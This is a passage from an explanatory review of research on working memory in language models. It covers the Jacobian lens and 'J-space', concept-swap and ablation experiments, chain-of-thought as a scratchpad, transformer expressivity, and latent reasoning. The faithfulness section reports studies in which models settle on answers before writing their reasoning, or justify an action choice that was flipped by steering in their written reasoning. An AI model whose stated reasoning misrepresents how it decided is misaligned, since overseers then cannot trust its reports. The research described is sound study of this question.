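*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score for a single token $w$ before the softmax. If $u_w$ is that token's row of $W_U$ (written as a column), $\Gamma$ is a learned scaling and $r$ is the number by which the normalisation divides, the score is

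$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{d_w \cdot h_\ell}{r}, \qquad \text{where } d_w = J_\ell^\top\,\Gamma\,u_w.$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the activation's dot product with each token's vector $d_w$. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues leave out $\Gamma$ and call $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$ the token's J-lens vector.

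Two older methods also translate activations into tokens. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to an intermediate layer's activations, which works near the top of the network but often produces gibberish lower down. The tuned lens uses a map trained to predict the model's output and tends to give the final answer too early. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps most reliably, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

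The J-lens also works only over a limited range of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, it produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers and only predicted the next token in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace in the layers between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

### From the lens to the J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a residual vector has numbers. With enough J-lens vectors in positive and negative amounts, it may therefore be possible to build any residual vector at all. To pick out only part of the stream, the definition has to limit how many vectors may take part. The J-space at a layer is the set of points

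$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i\, v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

where $S$ is a small set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder is everything else in the activation.

The choice of $k$ is partly arbitrary, and the vocabulary limits which concepts the lens can find. It shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", because the model's vocabulary has no single token for the whole word. (Gurnee and colleagues also tried variants that handle longer words and phrases.)

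A list of tokens also does not show which concepts are bound together. If the J-lens found "key", "Ben" and "Cara" above the question about Ana's key, the list would not show who had the key. The paper acknowledges that the model may link concepts in ways this method misses.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether a model uses these contents, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. They measured the amounts $c$ of two J-lens vectors in an activation, swapped the amounts and left the rest alone. If the matrix $V$ has the two vectors as its columns and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which recovers the amounts even when the vectors overlap, the new activation is

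$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h,$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. For example, with the vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the swap turns $(3,1,5)$ into $(1,3,5)$.

In the first test, the researchers told the model to think silently of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it. Asked for a sport, the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, it answered "Rugby". Across the categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, even though the researchers chose only items that had been outside the top ten before the swap.

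A high success rate is not surprising, because the lens is designed to find directions that make a model say particular words. The researchers therefore derived a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of these vectors accounted for only 6–7% of their variance. Yet when they rescaled this component and the remainder to the same size, swapping the J-space component succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

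The more important test used questions in which the swapped concept is not the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers. If the spider vector simply contained some "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

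They also repeated the two-part split on 90 two-step questions. This time the remainder had a larger effect, but most of that effect disappeared when they held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a separately derived vector | 59% | 61% |
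| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

These results support the same conclusion as the Texas-for-California swaps. The J-lens also revealed longer chains. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 topped the readout first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 appeared in the final layers.

Different operations can also use the same content, as the theory requires. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, possibly because the model represents small numbers in a form the lens does not capture.

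### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

People can keep something in mind while doing something else. To test whether a model can, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they applied the J-lens in the middle of "crookedly", the top token over a range of layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the readout and then, at higher layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence without mentioning fruit or numbers.

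These tokens almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention the subject. But mentioning the subject or the sum made them appear nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about something left it in the readout about as often as mentioning it did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Calling the subject irrelevant made it appear much less often than mentioning it did. So the experiment is better evidence that a concept can be present during an unrelated task than that the model deliberately keeps it there.

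Control is easier to see when the text stays the same and only the task changes. Models track the length of a line to break it in the right place. In one passage with lines of about 46 characters, when the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping any numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it had to give the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The pattern was similar across eleven passages. The model seems to bring the count into its J-space when a report or a further step requires it, which comes close to the functional test of control.

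In another experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, a model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country these suggested or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it.

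### What a model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest contents. At each position, they set the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. They left alone any vector whose token was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model would not lose the word it was about to produce. In the strongest version, they did this over the widest band of layers.

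Sonnet 4.5 was tested on fourteen tasks. The strongest removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, or judging sentiment or grammar. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance also dropped on code-breaking, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, translation and writing sonnets, to below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

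Gurnee and colleagues gave the model grade-school mathematics problems that it either had to answer directly or could work through in writing. Removing the J-space contents did much more damage when the model had to answer directly. The researchers think that the written steps replaced intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to hold in its J-space. This is plausible, since both versions used the same problems.

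The other tasks divide less neatly. The model got worse at trivia questions, even though they mostly require recall, but it still did well on multiple-choice exams. The paper suggests defining "automatic" tasks as those that do not need the J-space, but this makes it true by definition that automatic tasks can do without the J-space. The paper needs a separate way to decide which tasks are automatic, and it concedes that there is no general rule for predicting this.

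Gurnee and colleagues found the same division in a more targeted experiment that removed less. While Sonnet read a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Information about the language must therefore also exist outside the J-space, in a form the model can use for writing but apparently not for answering questions.

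### How much fits at once

Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity in several ways and got very different results. In one, they rebuilt activations by adding J-lens vectors one at a time, stopping when the next one improved the match less than another random direction did. In the workspace layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors. Together, those vectors explained less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

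Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. After the model had read the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". To count separate items, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma, however long the list became. At any single layer, one or two were present.

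The result was completely different when all the words in a list came from one category. Within a few words, nearly all 80 items appeared in the readout, including ones the model had not yet read. The model could not have remembered those, so the readout must reflect the category, with the individual words as parts of it.

When the category changed, the old one disappeared quickly. In one list, eight animals came before eight colours, and after a single colour the readout contained mostly colour words. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and vanished within a few words of the next block. The animals evidently faded because new and different content displaced them, not because of the number of tokens since the model had read them.

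The experiment measured how many of the listed words were active in one column at a time. The figure of six looks close to estimates of human capacity, but this measure is closer to the size of Cowan's focus of attention than to a memory span. Nobody asked the model to recall the list, and every word remained available in the cache. Even GPT-2 could predict a repeated list of ten unrelated nouns almost perfectly. The figure also depends on a cut-off at the top 25 tokens, although the researchers report that other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

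Another experiment gave the model two tasks at once. The model could think about two concepts while copying a sentence, and both concepts could appear at the same position. But it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic silently while keeping a concept in mind. Similarly, people reason more slowly while holding digits in memory. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate, and it is unclear whether the two tasks compete for room in the J-space or for the layers that do the computation.

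### Two workspace theorists respond

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company invited comments from several experts. Dehaene and Naccache were among those who responded. Before the paper was final, they exchanged ideas with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, and Anthropic ran some of the tests they suggested. Their commentary is therefore informed but not independent. They call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain.

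When a stimulus is strong enough for a person to become aware of it, brain activity jumps after about a quarter of a second into a widespread, self-sustaining state, which is called ignition. Exactly at the threshold, the same stimulus causes ignition only some of the time. Dehaene and Naccache initially wrote that Anthropic had not shown such an all-or-nothing entry into the J-space.

Anthropic then created ambiguous words by blending the input vectors of two countries in different proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the lower layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the way up, where the workspace seems to begin, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. This resembles one aspect of ignition. However, a model could select one reading of a word without the two readings competing for limited space, and the experiment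 does not show that the selected reading sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

They consider the transformer's lack of autonomous recurrent activity a key difference from the human workspace. Loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active even without new input, while a transformer computes only in response to a token. They accept that successive layers may partly serve the function of successive moments in the brain, and that generating text creates another kind of loop. They are also unsure how to compare the capacity of the J-space with that of the human workspace. They suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of separate contents, because its active tokens overlap so much in meaning.

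The experiment most relevant to working memory was adapted from research on conditioning. Animals can learn to link two stimuli that overlap in time without being aware of it, but according to Dehaene and Naccache, they need conscious access when one or two seconds separate the stimuli. Lindsey proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a variable number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was longer, but not when the two words were adjacent.

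This is the right kind of test because it varies the delay, but the commentary gives no figures, and the result has more than one explanation. The word "violin" stays in the cache during the gap, so removing the J-space may stop the model from finding the word or applying the rule, without erasing anything the model was holding.

### Which directions the lens favours

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues asked why the lens finds the contents it does. In four open models, they found that the mean of the Jacobians from individual texts looked quite unlike the individual Jacobians.

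Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian for a text and starting position $c$ and for an effect $\tau$ tokens later. The lens responds to a direction $v$ of length 1 with strength $\|J v\|$, where $J$ is the average of all the $K_{c,\tau}$. Ostrow and colleagues split this strength into three factors:

$$\|J v\| = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}_{a} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\rho_\tau} \times \underbrace{\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\rho_c}.$$

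Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, so the equation is true by construction. The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect, which is large if the effect grows through the layers and lasts over many tokens. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure whether the effect points the same way at different later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and in different contexts ($\rho_c$).

Each of the invented directions below affects ten later tokens differently. The effects all lie along one line, so a minus sign means an effect in the opposite direction.

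| Effect on the ten later tokens | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on the next token, then 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 on every token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternately 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 on every token in half of the contexts, −1 in the other half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The direction in the first row has the strongest immediate effect, but the lens gives it less than a third of the weight of the direction with a smaller, lasting effect. The lens completely misses the last two directions, even though a model could make good use of them.

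A real J-lens vector mixes the directions that the averaging favours, with each weighted by its strength and by how well its effects match the token. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers that learned to predict symbols from three hidden quantities. When they varied how long each quantity lasted, the lens ranked the three in the predicted order in every run. When they varied how fast the quantities changed from token to token, one run did not match the prediction at one of the two layers. They did not test these predictions in a large language model.

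The theory also fits the finding that the J-space accounts for only a small share of the variance in activations, since a direction can have large, consistent effects on later tokens even if it accounts for little of that variance. Ostrow and colleagues do not decide whether the J-space is a global workspace.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, reached a rather different view by applying the lens to Qwen3-8B, an open model from their employer, Alibaba. They squared the size of each Jacobian to measure how strongly one position affects another. Most of the total came from a few pairs of positions. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a neighbour, and most of the others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest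 values, it found intermediate concepts better.

However, this measure may underestimate lasting effects because it squares each effect before adding them up. An effect of 3 on one token scores 9, while effects of 0.1 on each of 100 tokens score only 1 in total, even though they add up to 10 if they all point the same way. The J-lens average adds the effects before their size is measured, so many weak effects can still matter.

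Yan and colleagues also interpret the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's later final-layer vectors. The two are identical if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian because a few values are much larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include the error from this mismatch in their analysis and find that it is larger for layers farther from the output.

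### How much of the persistence comes from the method

Some of the evidence that contents last depends on what the lens favours. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers the same token stayed at the top of the readout from one position to the next more often than when they shuffled the positions. They took this as a sign of abstract content that persists across positions. But a lens that gives more weight to lasting effects should tend to find slowly changing content, such as a topic, and miss content that changes with every word. The result is therefore weak evidence about how long the rest of the residual stream retains information. Ostrow and colleagues make a similar point about the copied sentence, where "orange" was relevant at every position, which makes it the kind of content the lens should find.

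Other results are harder to attribute to the choice of directions. The same lens found "orange" when the prompt mentioned citrus fruits and almost never when it did not, although the copied sentence was identical. It also detected the change from animals to colours within about a word, so it can hardly be missing everything sudden. And choosing directions for their lasting effects does not explain why swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

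Gurnee and colleagues also built a version of the lens that uses only an activation's effect on its own position, so it has no built-in preference for effects on later tokens. It found intermediate steps about as well, and removing its directions had similar effects on the model. The results on reasoning are therefore unlikely to depend on averaging over later tokens. The question of persistence remains open, because those tests looked for a concept at a chosen position and did not follow it through a text. Repeating the copying and list experiments with this version would be a better check. The method of Ostrow and colleagues could help too, because they also designed lenses that favour rapidly changing content.

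Researchers outside Anthropic also need to repeat the swaps and removals. Anthropic has released its code, and the website Neuronpedia has a demonstration on open models. Yan's and Ostrow's groups have examined how the lens works, but the main evidence that the J-space acts as a workspace comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

Even if a token is active at many positions in a row, the model has not necessarily maintained it. Each position has a new residual stream, so a token such as "orange" has to reach it through attention or arise there again. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads, 1% of those in the workspace layers, that are particularly good at copying J-space contents between positions. When they switched these heads off, the model could name a concept they had injected earlier only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number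 of random heads caused no such drop.

The J-space contents depend on the cache to get from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues note that the workspace doesn't need to maintain its state, because attention lets the model read from earlier positions. If "orange" is active at ten copied words in a row, the model may have passed it from each word to the next, or it may have retrieved it from the instruction ten times.

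## Chain-of-thought text used as a scratchpad

Attention can carry a result from one token position to a later one, but only into layers above the one that computed it. If the model writes the result down as text, the result returns as input to the first layer.

### From the top layer back to the bottom

Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs ten of them (an invented figure) to follow each handover of Ana's key. If it has to answer immediately, it can use ten layers to find that Ben gets the key from Ana and ten more to find that Cara gets it from Ben. Eight handovers use all 80 layers, so it can't follow a ninth.

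If the model may write first, it can produce "Ana has the key, then Ben, then Cara". To write "Ben", it looks up the last name it wrote, "Ana", and the sentence in which Ana gives the key away, which takes ten layers. The software then feeds the token "Ben" into layer 1 of the next column, where all 80 layers are available for the next handover. Each handover now costs a few tokens instead of ten more layers. With $T$ written tokens before the answer, a model with $L$ layers can perform up to

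$$2L(T+1)$$

operations in sequence, because each of the $T+1$ forward passes contains $2L$ of them.

The text about Ana's key is too short to need this. A model could even skip the tracking and name the last person to receive the key. That shortcut fails when several people swap different objects. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small models on multiple-choice puzzles of this kind, with these accuracies:

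| Objects | Guessing | Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | Llama 3.1 8B, written steps | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct answer | Qwen 2.5 7B, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 63% | 27% | 82% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 58% | 19% | 84% |
| 7 | 14% | 16% | 45% | 13% | 74% |

Without written steps, neither model did noticeably better than guessing. With five objects, Llama wrote 210 tokens on average, which allows 13,504 sequential operations instead of 64. But both models got worse at recommending films when they reasoned in writing first.

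In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps of calculations on what they called a scratchpad. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues got models to write out such steps without further training by putting worked examples in the prompt, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, largely with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

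### What extra tokens make possible

Theorists usually assume that each number in a transformer has about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. Under this assumption, a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve a problem for inputs of every length only if the problem is in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in this class using simple logic gates and gates that output the majority value of their inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than a power of $n$. Most theorists believe that tracking arbitrarily many swaps among five or more people is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

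Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written steps raise this limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey their results and later ones:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
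| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can, including tracking swaps, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a power of $n$ |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

For the abilities in the third and fourth rows, Merrill and Sabharwal assume idealised attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. They also let the model normalise part of a vector separately, which standard transformers don't do. The proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also don't establish the input length at which a particular model fails, and an 80-layer model might track every sequence of up to 50 swaps. A problem that needs $n^3$ steps would take a billion written tokens for an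 input of only 1,000.

Trained networks have trouble with long chains of dependent steps. Keiblinger (2025) tested this in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, using short programs in which one instruction determines whether the next one runs. Transformers failed as the chains got longer, while a one-layer LSTM, which updates a single state at each step, handled much longer ones. Keiblinger accepts that a written scratchpad can store state outside the network, but objects that an agent also receives a long stream of observations, which it still has to combine correctly when it makes a decision.

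A Turing machine reads and overwrites symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A transformer can't overwrite anything, so in the proof for Turing machines it writes a log of every step instead. To find out what is in the current cell, it adds up all the movements so far to get the cell's position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes generated tokens as a way around the architecture's lack of mutable memory. The tokens themselves never change, so the transformer has to find the latest entry. A head that picks an earlier one returns an outdated value, which is the error Wang and Sun found most often.

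The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) replaced the written steps with rows of dots and found that, on certain tasks, transformers did as well as with a real chain of thought. Like the filler tokens in Redwood's tests, dots allow more parallel work but carry no results back to the first layer, so a transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a very large number of them.

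### Seventeen bits per token

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. The 70-billion-weight Llama chooses each token using a vector of 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but reducing the vector to one token clearly loses some information. If the model gives "Ben" a probability of 60% and "Cara" 40%, the word "Ben" doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

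Whether this bottleneck matters depends on what has to pass through it. Naming one of seven people takes less than three bits. Seven people can hold seven keys in 5,040 different arrangements, so specifying one arrangement takes about 12.3 bits, which could in principle fit in one token. But no token stands for such an arrangement, so the model has to spell it out in several. Other states, such as a faint preference among many options, are hard to write down at all.

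However, later positions can read more than the word itself, because written tokens have cache entries like any other tokens. The entry for "Ben" might encode that he got the key from Ana and that one more handover follows.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. They conclude that only the tokens carry information from one forward pass to the next. This is the argument that the cache is redundant, and it has the same weakness. With a cache, the person would also find private notes behind every word, and the MEMENTO experiment indicates that such notes can hold useful information that the words leave out.

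Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried to measure what single vectors in a written solution contain. They transplanted the vector at one token of the solution into a run in which the model had to answer the same problem directly. Without a transplant, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 8.7% of school mathematics problems directly. At least one transplant led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those for which the written solution was wrong.

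That figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers tried every written token in about half the layers, which comes to thousands of attempts for a typical problem. When they replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same length, 20.7% of the attempts still succeeded. Vectors from the first quarter of the chain also worked more often than those from the last quarter, even though the last quarter should contain more finished results. Successful transplants often made the model write out steps after all, so many of these vectors may convey an approach to the problem rather than its solution.

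In their later study, Mehrafarin and Konstas combined the vectors from each question's chain into one direction, pointing towards the successful vectors and away from the others. They then turned the last vector of the direct prompt in that direction. Llama's average accuracy on 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by writing a full chain, and it generated about 19 tokens instead of 197. But they needed the correct answers to sort the vectors, so some of these directions may simply favour the right option.

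### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A scratchpad serves as memory only if later steps use what earlier ones recorded. Most researchers who study written reasoning instead ask whether the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reveals how the model actually reached its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. Before it reaches 42, the program has to write 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but these numbers don't explain the calculation. The program would work just as well if it added ten to each number when writing it and subtracted ten when reading it back, though a human reader would then misunderstand the text.

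The most direct way to test whether a model uses its chain-of-thought text is to alter that text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about invented names, along with questions that each took two to six lookups in a row. The model wrote down each name it found. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced one of these names and let the model continue, it gave the answer that follows from the new name in 88.2% of cases.

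They also left the text unchanged and replaced only the layer 8 vectors at the name's position. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same vectors at a random position. They conclude that editing text exaggerates how much the answer depends on the steps. But a weaker effect is unsurprising, because the keys and values in the lower layers still encode the old name. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, replacing vectors had the predicted effect in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six, so its answers depended less on the written steps in longer problems, where those steps should be most useful.

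How much a model depends on its written reasoning also varies between tasks. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of a model that makes navigation decisions from images, and the model's decision score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When the same kind of model predicted a path, replacing its reasoning raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

Models trained to reason at length are harder to mislead. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, false facts, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine open models, using only problems that all nine could solve. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less reliably when the change came early, and larger models did better. Before recovering, the models often wrote something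 like "wait" or "let me check", and recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning kept its content but removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy.

A model that recovers in this way may still use its scratchpad. The problem remains in the context window, so the model can check a suspicious step against it or work the step out again. Most chains also repeat information, so when one copy is altered or deleted, the model can use another. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered or deleted single steps and found that models could often recover the answer from the other steps.

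Sometimes the model has an answer before it writes one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from their activations. They also interrupted the models to make them answer immediately. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, both methods gave the final answer long before the text showed it, and stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On harder science questions, early answers were near chance and improved as the text progressed, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Stopping early on these questions saved only up to 30% of the tokens.

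A model may choose an action even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases predict whether a model would use a tool before it had written any reasoning. When they changed its activations to push it towards the opposite choice, between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its written reasoning.

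Probes can mislead, however. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined points in a chain just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe on the activations at those points identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that finds the right answer just before the model writes it may therefore detect only the next word. In another model, on MMLU questions, the final answer was instead easier to decode than the next candidate. The objection to probes applies less to Boppana and colleagues' interruptions, because the models had to produce the answer themselves.

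The evidence so far suggests that models use written steps as memory mainly when they can't do the task without them, as one would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard tasks. The J-space experiments are consistent with this, because removing the J-space's contents hurt performance in mathematics much less when the model could write down its steps.

### Vectors instead of words

A model could avoid the 17-bit limit by feeding back a vector without turning it into a word. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares two designs that do this. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the final vector at one position becomes the input at the next. A looped transformer sends the vectors at all positions through the same layers again.

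| Design | What returns to the first layer | Amount per step | Readable as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | The vectors at every position | Thousands of numbers per position | No |
| Coconut | The final vector of the newest position | Thousands of numbers | No |
| Chain of thought | One token | At most about 17 bits | Yes |

One objection to treating the residual stream as working memory is that a layer can't use results computed by later layers. Looping answers this objection by running the earlier layers again once those results are available.

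Xu and Sato show that vectors are also better for work that a model can do in parallel. Combining 100 swaps in pairs, for instance, takes 99 operations but only seven parallel rounds. A chain of thought needs about one step per operation, while a looped model or Coconut needs about one per round. In the proof, the vectors can grow with the size of the problem, because they have to hold all the results of a round at once. Written reasoning is better for estimating some quantities that are too hard to count exactly, because choosing tokens at random lets a model draw samples.

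*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) notes that a looped model can also imitate written reasoning directly, with each loop reproducing one step of a chain. Zhou and Lu construct models that combine the two approaches, looping $L$ times for each token they write. With ten loops, such a model writes a tenth as many tokens, and a reader sees only every tenth state. Their proof assumes that the cache already contains the right entries, and they only conjecture that it is relevant to real language models.

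When a model reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, researchers can't test its steps by editing text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes replacing the vector at one step and measuring how the later steps and the answer change.

### Paper, inner speech or part of the mind

The word "scratchpad" suggests notes on paper, which help a person remember but aren't part of memory. By that standard, a model that copies "Cara" from its own text has remembered no more than someone who reads a phone number off a sheet. Levy and colleagues object that paper supplements a memory people already have. Someone doing long multiplication on paper still carries digits in their head, while a transformer can return a result to its first layer only by writing it out. The model's notes also contain statements that weren't in the text before, such as "Ben has the key now".

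Inner speech is a closer match in some ways. In Baddeley's phonological loop, people silently repeat words to put them back into a short-term store, much as each token a model produces returns as input. Both work in sequence and use words. But written tokens stay in the context window without rehearsal, while the loop holds very little and quickly loses what isn't repeated. People can also still reason when the loop is full of digits, but Llama and Qwen could only guess about shuffled objects without written steps.

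The third reading comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address where another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook is always with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it automatically and he accepted its contents when he wrote them down.

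A scratchpad meets the first two conditions better than Otto's notebook, since attention reaches every written token without a separate decision to look it up. Trust is less automatic, because reasoning models sometimes recheck and correct what they have written. Clark and Chalmers were mainly concerned with lasting beliefs, but they also mentioned calculations with pen and paper, which are closer to what a model does.

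The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can constantly affect a mind without being part of it. Robert Rupert adds that notebooks lack typical features of human memory, such as interference from similar material learned earlier. Rupert's objection has less force against a scratchpad, because models do confuse current values with outdated ones in their context. Adams and Aizawa's objection is harder to answer if the system is the network alone, because the network ends at its last layer and the scratchpad is outside it. But the network by itself produces only the probabilities for one token. The system that writes whole answers also includes the software that feeds each token back, and the scratchpad is as much a part of that system as the layers are.

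This argument may be too broad, since a user's prompt is in the same window and the model reads it in the same way. Clark and Chalmers could exclude the prompt with their last condition, because Otto accepted his own notes when he wrote them. But when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put a different name into Qwen's reasoning, the model usually continued from it as it would have from its own words.

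## Limited capacity: what memory tests measure in language models

A transformer can attend to every word in its context window, so it isn't obvious why its memory should be limited. Yet language models often do badly on tests that psychologists use to measure working memory capacity, and some researchers have concluded that the models have a limit like the human one.

### The n-back task and ChatGPT

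In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and has to say whether each one is the same as the letter $n$ places earlier. These are the right answers for a short series with $n = 2$:

| Letter | Letter two places earlier | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| b | – | No |
| f | – | No |
| b | b | Yes |
| k | f | No |
| f | b | No |
| k | k | Yes |
| k | f | No |

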